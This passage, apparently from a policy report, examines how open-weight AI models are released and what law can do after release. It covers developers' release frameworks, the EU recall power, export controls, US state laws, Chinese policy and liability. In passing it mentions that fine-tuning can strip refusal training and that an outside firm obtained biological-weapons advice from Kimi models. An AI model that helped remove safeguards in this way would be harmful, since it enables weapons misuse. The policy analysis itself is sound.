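A developer can partly correct for the curse by treating other companies' restraint as evidence. If several rivals have examined similar models and kept the weights private, the developer should ask what they found before publishing its own. Companies may also keep weights private to protect their profits, so their restraint is informative only when they explain it. A company that shares its test results helps others avoid releasing a hazardous model.

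Deciding together would do more to prevent a mistaken release. If six of the ten companies in the example had to agree before any of them published, the chance of such a mistake would fall to about 1 in 7,000. This assumes that their errors are independent, but companies that rely on the same few biology tests will tend to miss the same hazards. Giving every company a veto would make it too easy to block a beneficial release. If each company had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging such a release dangerous, at least one would block it about 65 per cent of the time. The most pessimistic company would decide the outcome, and the public could lose a useful model because one company made an error or wanted to avoid competition. However, a mistaken veto leaves the weights private, so the companies can vote again when they know more.

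## How developers' release policies allow for irreversibility

A company can publish a model's weights without its rivals' agreement, so each release depends on the developer's own policy. The usual safety policies suit hosted models better than open-weight ones. When Tse and colleagues adapted a general framework for open weights, they found that many of its rules rely on the developer being able to restrict access, monitor use or undo a release.

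Because released weights cannot be recalled, developers have tried setting a stricter limit on dangerous abilities, testing a strengthened version of the model, widening access in stages and keeping some abilities out of the weights. Some developers of leading open-weight models have published little about any of these measures.

Published policies are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the policies of 12 developers and concludes that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decisions from its policy or tell whether it had kept its promises. A company that adopted every leading practice in use among the 12 would score only 54 per cent, and the median company scores about a third of that.

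### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI published a detailed policy specifically for open weights. The policy is voluntary and covers only models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of the best models available. Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider four dimensions of a release.

| Dimension | What the developer considers | How publishing the weights changes it |
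|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people use the model, and under what oversight | Anyone can run it anywhere, out of the developer's sight |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm | More people can misuse or alter it, sometimes with unforeseen effects |
| Enabling capability | What harmful work the model makes possible | The relevant ability is whatever a well-resourced group could get from it by fine-tuning |
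| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand harm and recover | Defenders can use and adapt the model too |

The risk a release creates depends on the environment, the threats and the model's capability, while resilience determines how much of that risk society can absorb. A model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable in a few years, for example if nearly all DNA suppliers had begun to screen their orders.

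Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year seek dangerous help from a model. If a provider's filters and bans stop 95 per cent of them, 50 succeed. If the weights are public and the model's refusals stop only 20 per cent, 800 succeed. The open model's help would have to be one-sixteenth as dangerous for the total risk to be the same.

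AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* takes the opposing view that precautionary rules draw mainly on the practices of closed developers and discourage the release of capable open models whose properties are uncertain. This objection is strongest when nobody has demonstrated the dangerous ability, because a developer with a low threshold would then withhold a useful model on suspicion alone. Tse and colleagues partly accept the point and suggest that thresholds could rise over time if outside testers and defenders make good use of open models. That may happen sooner in cybersecurity than in biology, where new defences take much longer to reach people.

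The framework sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights in full, but only if the risk would remain acceptable after someone removed the safeguards. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage the release, for example by giving access to vetted researchers or offering a hosted service while deciding whether to release the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release and reassesses the model.

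The yellow zone differs most from its equivalent for hosted models. A provider hosting a model would normally manage a moderate danger with identity checks, filters and customer oversight, but a developer can't keep those controls if it releases the weights.

Tse and colleagues acknowledge that a developer cannot reverse a release if it later reclassifies the model as red. Any response then has to come from the wider ecosystem, including model-sharing sites, hosting companies and other developers. They suggest watching publicly posted derivatives and sharing early warnings between organisations. Misuse of a similar hosted model might also hint at how people are using downloaded copies. The framework does not settle who is responsible when someone modifies a model to cause harm.

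The framework is also imprecise about where the threshold lies. Tse and colleagues recommend judging the four dimensions together, with no separate test for each, so two careful developers could give the same model different ratings. Simulated tampering gives only a lower bound on what attackers could extract from a model, but Tse and colleagues describe it as a way to find an upper bound. A developer that treated the result as an upper bound could put the model in the wrong zone.

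### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners had access in controlled settings during the delay. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026). eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly delayed open weights for safety reasons.

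Tse and colleagues illustrate their approach with Z.AI's release. In their account, vetted partners evaluated the model first, Z.AI then widened access to the hosted version, and it published the weights only when the safety evaluations were complete. Press reports confirm that the weights came last, but they disagree about who could use the model before then. Axios and *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) report that only selected partners had access, while eWeek reports that Z.AI reserved only the sensitive exploit features for partners. The framework cites only Z.AI's statement of 14 August, which the company made before the later steps happened.

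It is also unclear what could have extended the delay. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives the model's test scores but no findings from the partners' evaluation. On CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent and Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8 per cent. On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting them, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Fable 5 scored 78.0 per cent. Tse and colleagues reserve the most intensive testing and an outside audit for models that exceed the best hosted ones, so whether GLM-5.3 should have received them depends on which test is used for the comparison.

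The delay had a plausible benefit. Z.AI said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws in other people's software, and two more weeks gave the owners time to repair some of them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. An early copy of the model card lists 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions.

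A two-week delay would achieve much less against a biological hazard, since even the software that screens DNA orders took ten months to update. The model card lists no biology tests. By August, a delay over biology might have come too late anyway, because people could already download GLM-5.2, which has the same base model as GLM-5.3 and so most of the same knowledge. A developer concerned about biology therefore has to decide before it publishes the first model in a family.

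### Thinking Machines' stages

Thinking Machines proposes widening access to a model in stages before publishing its weights. A release might begin with limited access to a hosted model for a small group, then expand to monitored public use. Customers could next fine-tune the model on the company's servers, and the company could publish the weights last. It does not treat this sequence as fixed, and a release need not end in open weights.

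Each stage is meant to produce evidence or defences. Early access lets defenders find weaknesses before attackers can use the model. Vetted safety researchers can study its internal workings, and monitored public use may show how people try to misuse it. At each stage, the company aims to choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

Hosted fine-tuning offers some of the benefits of open weights, because customers can train the model on their own data, but the provider can still monitor them and revoke their access. Thinking Machines acknowledges that this allows more serious misuse than ordinary hosted access does. The company runs such a service, Tinker, so it also has a commercial reason to recommend this stage. Hosted fine-tuning does not help a hospital that cannot send its records to another company, or a researcher who needs a permanent copy of the model.

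The company has yet to publish its stopping rules. It says it still has to work out what evidence should justify each step, how to allow for uncertainty, what changes should pause a release and how to measure whether society is ready. Until it does, it has a great deal of discretion in deciding what counts as "the most open option the evidence supports". It judged Inkling mainly by comparing it with open models already available to download, and expects to need a different approach as its models get closer to the frontier.

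The question of readiness is especially difficult for biology. Thinking Machines wants the stages to move fast enough that what defenders learn stays relevant, and its examples of successful defence come from cybersecurity. If it waited for broad DNA screening or better vaccine manufacturing, it might have to keep a model hosted for years. By then the model would probably be obsolete, and the people who wanted open weights would have gone without them.

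### Moonshot's removal of cyber data

Moonshot AI tried to reduce the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing it. The company announced the model on 24 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning exercises but kept the model's general coding skills.

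On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent, while a similar version without the measures scored 90.5 per cent. The measures therefore reduced the model's ability, but it still outperformed its predecessor. These scores are for the model before anyone fine-tunes it, so they do not show how easily an attacker could restore the lost ability.

Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit is much looser than the one Tse and colleagues propose, because the frontier includes hosted models. Moonshot could meet its aim and still publish a model as capable as the best hosted one, but without the hosted model's filters and account bans.

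AsiaOne mentions no comparable step for biology, although Mindgard had reported only weeks earlier that it had obtained advice on biological weapons from two Kimi models. Government policy may partly explain the emphasis on cyberattacks. A week before the announcement, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws.

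Removing data might work better for biology than for hacking, because hacking depends heavily on the programming skills that Moonshot wanted to keep. OpenAI did filter biology out of the training data for its open-weight models, though it is doubtful that this had much effect. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* says that the company reused its filters from GPT-4o.

### The Open Safety Framework and Meta's thresholds

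Reflection AI released Beam's weights on 16 October 2026, according to *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026). The company rated Beam "Limited" in all four categories of the Open Safety Framework: biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

Reflection AI rates a model Limited if, compared with similar open-weight models, it does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or materially expand the threats. The rating therefore measures the danger a model adds rather than how dangerous it is, so a model can be Limited even if it outscores experts on dangerous pathogens, as Beam does.

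Reflection does not name the framework's author when it explains the rating, which matters because a company that writes its own standard can also loosen it. Reflection did the assessment itself, although outside organisations tested some of the model's other risks. It published the technical report in November, too late for outside experts to challenge the biology results before the release.

Reflection says it filtered personal information and sexual material out of Beam's training data, but it leaves filters for particular harms to future models. Beam's main built-in protection against biological misuse is therefore its refusal training, which fine-tuning can remove.

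Meta's *Our Open Source Approach* (2025) explains that the company sets its risk thresholds by how much a model would help bring about particular threat scenarios, and that it also considers the model's benefits. One scenario is the spread of medium-impact biological or chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. Another is the spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled people.

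Meta's decision on Code World Model also depended on a comparison with existing open models, after which Meta placed the model within the "moderate" risk threshold. That conclusion is reasonable for a 32-billion-parameter model built to write code. It provides less guidance for Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and was, according to Meta, the most capable American open-weight model when Meta released the weights in October 2026.

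The non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) credits Meta's policy with the only thresholds based on outcomes, but says the policy sets the trigger for safeguards too high and doesn't make clear who has the authority to make decisions. By summer 2026, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth place in the institute's ranking.

### Who decides and what happens afterwards

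In all of these cases, the company that wanted to publish the model also decided whether it was safe enough. OpenAI had its Safety Advisory Group assess gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines consulted four outside organisations, but both companies kept the final decision. Tse and colleagues also rely on the developer's own risk committees and review boards. Commercial interests can influence such decisions. Reflection was competing for customers with Chinese open models, and Meta released Muse Spark Open one day before Beam.

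The policies differ more in the evidence they count against a release and in what they offer if someone finds a hazard later.

| Policy | Evidence against release | Response to a later discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI and Z.AI framework | A model crosses a red line | Action by model-sharing sites, hosts and others |
| OpenAI, for gpt-oss | A strengthened version reaches the "High" level or greatly exceeds other open models | General procedures for safety incidents |
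| Thinking Machines | Material added risk; detailed stopping rules still to come | Not yet set out |
| Open Safety Framework, for Beam | A material advantage to attackers, compared with similar open models | Further safety research and testing tools |
| Meta, for Code World Model | Added risk of a catastrophic scenario, compared with existing open models | Lessons from outside testers |
| Moonshot, for Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber ability beyond the existing frontier | No plan reported |

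OpenAI's High level and the red lines in the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework do not loosen when another developer releases a stronger model, which makes them especially useful for open weights. But a fixed limit can block a release that would add almost nothing to the existing risk, so OpenAI also considered marginal risk when it assessed gpt-oss.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and some other leading developers have said less about what would stop them from releasing a model. Özcan and colleagues criticised DeepSeek and Alibaba for their lack of published tests. Tse and colleagues cite the peer review of DeepSeek's R1 model as good practice in documentation. But the reviewed paper appeared in September 2025, almost eight months after DeepSeek had published the weights, so the review could not affect the decision to release them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives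 failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral.

The better-known safety programmes also have gaps. In its 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute concluded that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Z.AI had spoken more openly about existential risk but had not produced quantitative plans to address it. Z.AI has since helped write a framework for open weights, but the framework leaves the threshold to holistic judgment.

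Promises about what happens after release are the weakest part of these policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds procedures for detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents. After investigating an incident involving gpt-oss, however, OpenAI could do little except warn people and ask others to act.

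Detecting the hazard is also difficult. Tse and colleagues say that methods for monitoring open weights after release are underdeveloped, and cite Meta as an example of a developer that acknowledges this, in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta hopes to learn from the wider community's tests of its models, but it can use those lessons to improve only later models.

Developers could still promise more than they do in these policies. Tse and colleagues mention proposals for developers to prepare emergency response plans. For a biological hazard, such a plan could name the people who must read outside reports and set a deadline for their reply, since Mindgard waited weeks to hear from Moonshot. It could also include agreements with the main hosting companies to suspend a model after a credible warning, and a confidential way to alert DNA suppliers and health agencies. The developer would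 have to make these arrangements before publishing the weights.

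## What the law can require after release

A developer's promises about what it will do after a release are voluntary, but governments can order it to act. The European Union (EU) has an explicit power to demand the recall of an AI model. American and Chinese officials facing the same biological hazard would have to rely on laws written mainly for other problems. These orders bind companies, so they can get a model removed from a download page or a hosting service much more easily than from a private machine.

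### The EU's recall power

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's supply, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding.

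Providers must comply with such a "request". The Commission can impose fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, under the European Commission's *Article 92*. Open weights make this easier because the experts can download the model.

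The Act defines recall only for an AI system, meaning a product built around a model, so it is less clear what a provider would have to do to recall a model itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, a copy of the Act's definitions, defines recall as any measure "aiming to achieve" the system's return to the provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use. If a court applied the same definition to models, a provider might comply by deleting its download page, warning users and asking hosting companies to stop running the model, even though copies on private machines would still work.

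The power covers foreign developers and free downloads. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) count a direct download as one way of placing a model on the EU market, wherever its developer is based. Developers outside the EU must generally appoint a representative inside it. This gives the Commission a contact in the EU, but the Commission may still struggle to collect a fine from a company with no business in Europe.

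Article 53 of the EU AI Act excuses developers of open-source models from some paperwork, but not if the model poses systemic risk, which roughly means large-scale danger from the abilities of the most advanced models. Recital 104 adds that openness alone is not enough to exempt these models from the Act's duties. The Act presumes that a model has such advanced abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that level.

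### Models and people outside the power

Biological design tools mostly fall outside these rules. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, images or video. A tool that produces only protein sequences does not fit that description, however dangerous it is. The test is only indicative, but to count such a tool as general-purpose, the Commission would have to argue that it could competently perform a wide range of tasks.

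A legal definition based on the most advanced models is also awkward for hazards that take years to find, because a language model's age could weaken the case against it. The Commission expects the standard set by the abilities of "the most advanced models" to rise. If researchers found a biological hazard in a two-year-old model, its developer could argue that the model was no longer among the most advanced and so no longer posed systemic risk in the legal sense. The developer would have to prove this if the model had passed the 10²⁵ threshold, and the Commission could reply that the danger to public health was as great as ever.

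The Act also gives the Commission little power over people who modify models. Someone who fine-tunes a model becomes its provider only if the work takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own filtered model with about 0.06 per cent as much text as its original training used. The attack would have needed to be some 600 times larger to make the attacker a provider. The Commission set the limit high to spare the many people who adapt models for harmless purposes, since a low limit would burden them without deterring a terrorist. But someone who publishes a version of a model with its refusals removed will therefore seldom count as a provider whom the Commission can order to recall it.

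Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply with the Act, until 2 August 2027. These models include Llama 3.1 405B, the open-weight model in Brent and McKelvey's study.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the EU adopted in July, delayed the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems but did not change this date. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole charge of AI systems whose maker developed the underlying model. This makes it simpler to act against OpenAI's use of an OpenAI model than against the many companies that build products on someone else's open weights, since national authorities generally supervise those companies.

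The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, through which it could learn of a hazard. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

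Staffing may limit how quickly the Commission could act on a biological warning. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code had wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit. By October, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

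### What the Code of Practice expects

Developers can show they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The chapter on the most dangerous models, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires every signatory to assess the risk that its model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Before putting a model on the market, signatories must judge that risk acceptable, leaving a safety margin for abilities that tests missed or that improve later.

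The code does not forbid open weights, but its requirements are harder to meet with them. Safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning for the way the developer plans to distribute the model. Refusal training alone would be a weak safeguard for a model that anyone can download. The code's examples of suitable measures include filtering the training data and widening access in steps, with the weights withheld at first.

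After release, signatories must keep looking for signs that the risk has become unacceptable. The code suggests collecting reports from users, paying people who find faults and watching public forums. A developer can do all of these without seeing how people use their copies of the model. Signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They normally may not delay publication of an evaluator's findings by more than 30 business days, but they can if publication would materially increase the danger.

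A developer that has signed the code must update its risk report when something undermines its reasons for thinking the model safe. The code's examples include people connecting the model to new tools, a similar model causing a serious incident, and researchers inventing better tests, all of which could reveal a biological hazard after release. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the developer must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". The code's example of a restriction is a change to the licence, but a new licence would not affect copies that people already hold under the old one.

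Two of the duties end before the danger does. Signatories have to protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish them, which is sensible because anyone can then obtain them. The duty to monitor a model lasts until its "retirement" from the market. On a literal reading, a developer that withdrew its model because of a biological hazard might then be free to stop watching for misuse, just when the remaining copies were most worrying. A reading based on the code's purpose would avoid this, because other people may still be supplying the model and signatories are supposed to interpret the code in light of its aim of reducing risk.

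### Export controls and published weights

In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the most forceful American action against an AI model so far. The Commerce Department most likely relied on its export regulations, which cover "technology" as well as physical goods. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The department can impose a licence requirement immediately by letter, without the public consultation that a new rule would need.

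Rozenshtein considers this legal basis plausible but uncertain, mainly because it is unclear what Anthropic was exporting. Model weights are the clearest example of technology, but a hosted model's weights never leave the provider's servers. Officials could instead argue that dangerous answers are controlled technology, or that access to the model is an export. Export law has not traditionally covered foreign customers who use American software over the internet, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend it to remote access.

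American export law generally does not cover published weights, even though they leave the developer's servers as an export would, because it exempts technology that is already public. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, to the export control list. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the rule expressly excluded weights that a developer had "published", meaning made available without limits on further distribution. The Trump administration later rescinded the whole rule.

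The exemption makes practical sense because a licence requirement cannot make a file secret again once anyone can download it. Just Security argues that controls on open models would be widely evaded, disrupt innovation and reduce American influence, and prefers deciding how to release each model according to its risks. But a blanket exemption has the odd result that a company might need a licence to send a biologically hazardous model to one foreign laboratory, but not after releasing the model to everyone.

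Export controls on a model's answers would not solve the problem. Another article in Just Security notes that export rules assume separate transfers of fixed information between known parties, whereas a model produces unlimited answers for users who may be anonymous. If the model is hosted, officials can at least hold the provider responsible for those answers. If someone runs a downloaded copy at home, there is no provider, and the answers may never cross a border.

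Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that export controls can still help if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. One obvious chokepoint is the period before publication, when a single company holds the weights. Another is the supply of advanced chips, though chip controls slow the training of future models more than the use of existing ones.

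### From monitoring to restricting Chinese models

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, recommended against restricting open weights in July 2024, in the American government's main study of the subject. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act if the risks increased. The advice was based on marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add to what existing technology already poses, and it suited models that had shown little ability to help with weapons.

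Monitoring helps a government keep the option of restricting models that have not yet been released. It does much less about models already published, since officials who notice a danger in 2026 cannot restrict a model released in 2025. The NTIA's approach therefore depends on the danger growing gradually enough for officials to notice it in one model before anyone publishes a worse one.

By 2026 the debate in Washington had turned to Chinese models. Lawfare describes reports that the Trump administration was considering placing Moonshot AI on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and issuing an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were also possible. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models.

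Of these proposals, liability for hosts would have the most effect on weights that are already public. But it would sort models by nationality rather than biological danger, so it would cover a harmless Chinese model but not a hazardous American one. It would also push users towards hosts in other countries or towards running the models themselves. According to Lawfare, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence the day after the June order and promoted it as a model that borders could not cut off.

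American courts might also limit such measures. Judges in the 1990s treated encryption source code as speech, and a developer could argue that weights deserve the same protection. Weights are less like speech in that people cannot read them, and the question remains unsettled.

### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 1047, which came close to becoming law, would have required developers of the most expensive models, before training began, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Early critics feared that this would make open weights illegal, because no developer could shut down a stranger's copy. Legislators therefore limited the duty to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. In an emergency, a developer that had published its weights would have had to switch off its own service, but not the copies other people held.

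California's SB 1047 addressed published copies mainly by restricting their release. It would have forbidden developers to make a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would enable a critical harm, such as a biological weapon that caused mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. His objection is reasonable for biology, where many design tools are small.

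A year later Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which relies on transparency. Since January 2026, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations have had to publish certain information when they release such a model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety policy. These duties also apply to open-weight models, because the law counts letting others copy or modify a model as deploying it.

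California law requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents as actual harm from a catastrophic risk, stolen weights that lead to injury, and certain failures of control. A researcher's discovery that a published model could help someone make a weapon would not obviously qualify until somebody was hurt. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, but the law gives no one the power to order a recall.

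New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. Both laws can therefore help the public learn of a danger, but neither gives officials a way to remove a released model.

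### China's guidance and draft export controls

China's government has informal power over its developers that American officials lack. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that it can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights "through legal or other means". Webster infers that officials did not consider the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for both open source and stronger control of AI risks. Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance the two.

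The country's AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance for developers and users. Its first version, in 2024, advised developers to keep sensitive material on biological weapons out of training data. The second, in 2025, also warned that open-source models pass their flaws to the models built on them and make it easier for criminals to train harmful ones. Version 3.0 appeared in September 2026. Advice of this kind applies to published weights, but it works before release and provides no mechanism for recalling them.

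The export controls that China proposed in October 2026 would have legal force, but the AI items that drew attention concern malware and the discovery of software flaws, so they would not stop the release of a model on biological grounds. If officials treated posting weights online as an export, the cyber rules could prevent some open releases altogether. Even then, they would restrict the Chinese developer before publication and would not apply to a copy already on a server in Germany.

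China has more control over services hosted at home. Özcan and colleagues note that its 2023 rules for generative AI cover both open and closed models but focus on matters such as content and user rights. Officials could use their authority over Chinese hosting companies to have a hazardous model quickly removed from domestic services, but foreign hosts would have no duty to remove it.

A warning about a biological hazard might still change policy on future releases. Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher quoted by Shen (2026), suggests that as open models come closer to posing the same cyber and biological risks as the leading hosted models, the Chinese government may decide they are too dangerous to release. It could then act faster than the EU and with less explanation. A sudden end to Chinese open releases would be a loss for developers and users elsewhere, since many of the strongest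 open-weight models come from China.

### Liability for modified models

Lawyers disagree about whether a model's original developer should share liability when someone else removes its safeguards and uses it to cause harm. Those in favour argue that the dangerous knowledge came from the original weights and that only the developer could have tested them before release. They add that the person who altered the model may be anonymous or unable to pay. Those against reply that the developer did not choose the alteration and could not prevent or detect it, and that fear of lawsuits would lead developers to keep useful models private.

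One of the main disputes over SB 1047 was whether developers should be responsible for modified versions of their models. The bill would have required the original developer of a covered model to take reasonable care over derivatives, unless someone else fine-tuned the model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations at a cost of more than $10 million. Whoever did so would have become the responsible developer of the result. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that the bill would punish original developers for other people's misuse. Its defenders replied that reasonable care is a familiar standard, and that a company could meet it by testing for foreseeable modifications.

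The defenders have the better argument when the modification is easy and predictable. Every developer of open weights knows that some people will train away the refusals, so it is fair to expect developers to test what the model can do without them. The critics' argument is stronger when an attacker adds most of the dangerous ability, for example by training a harmless model on a new biological dataset. A limit based on computing power does not separate these cases well, because a small amount of training on the right data could add more dangerous ability than a large amount on ordinary text.

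The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Somebody who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then supplies it can become liable as a manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. That exemption could protect a university that publishes weights, but perhaps not a company that publishes them to attract customers.

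Under the directive, a manufacturer can generally escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover. A developer might use this defence if the danger came from a kind of biology that nobody had recognised. The defence would be much less convincing if the developer had not tried a known form of worst-case testing that would have found the hazard.

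Liability can encourage better testing, but it cannot retrieve the weights. The incentive is also limited, because a pandemic could cause far more damage than any developer could pay for. If a $10 billion disaster could bankrupt a company, the company has no more financial reason to avoid a $1 trillion one.

### Orders to developers, hosts and users

The laws and proposals differ most in whom they bind once the weights are public.

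| Measure | What it can do before release | Whom it binds afterwards | Copies it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Require risk assessment; restrict supply | The model's provider | The provider's own page and service; others only with their co-operation |
| US export controls | Require a licence for unpublished weights | Mainly providers of hosted models | Few, once the weights are public |
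| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Require published safety information | Developers, who must report incidents | None |
| Proposed US liability for hosting Chinese models | Nothing directly | American hosting companies | Copies of Chinese models on their servers |
| Chinese guidance and government pressure | Discourage or stop a release | Chinese developers and hosts | Copies on services in China |
| Criminal law on biological weapons | Nothing directly | Anyone who tries to make a weapon | None, though police may seize a suspect's machine |

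Most of the duties that could prevent a biological hazard from spreading apply before release, when the developer has the only copy. Afterwards, the developer can report what it knows and stop distributing the model, but further action depends on other people. Contracts are a weak way to bind them. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though Meta's licence prohibited it. Private users who break a licence are harder to identify than an army.

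Hosting companies and model-sharing sites are the best target for a law on hazards found after release. Legislators could let an authority order them to suspend a named model and its known derivatives for a short period while experts check the evidence. Such an order should depend on the danger, whether the model is American, Chinese or European. It would need a clear standard of proof and a quick appeal, or it would repeat the faults that Rozenshtein criticises in the Fable 5 order. It would not affect hosts in other countries unless their governments acted too.

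Governments could go further and make it a crime to possess a hazardous model's weights. This would give police a reason to act before anyone built a weapon, and it would persuade most honest users to delete their copies. But enforcing the ban thoroughly would mean searching private machines for files that millions of people had downloaded legally, and a hospital that missed the notice could break the law without knowing it. The ban would also do little to deter someone already planning mass murder, which carries a far heavier penalty.
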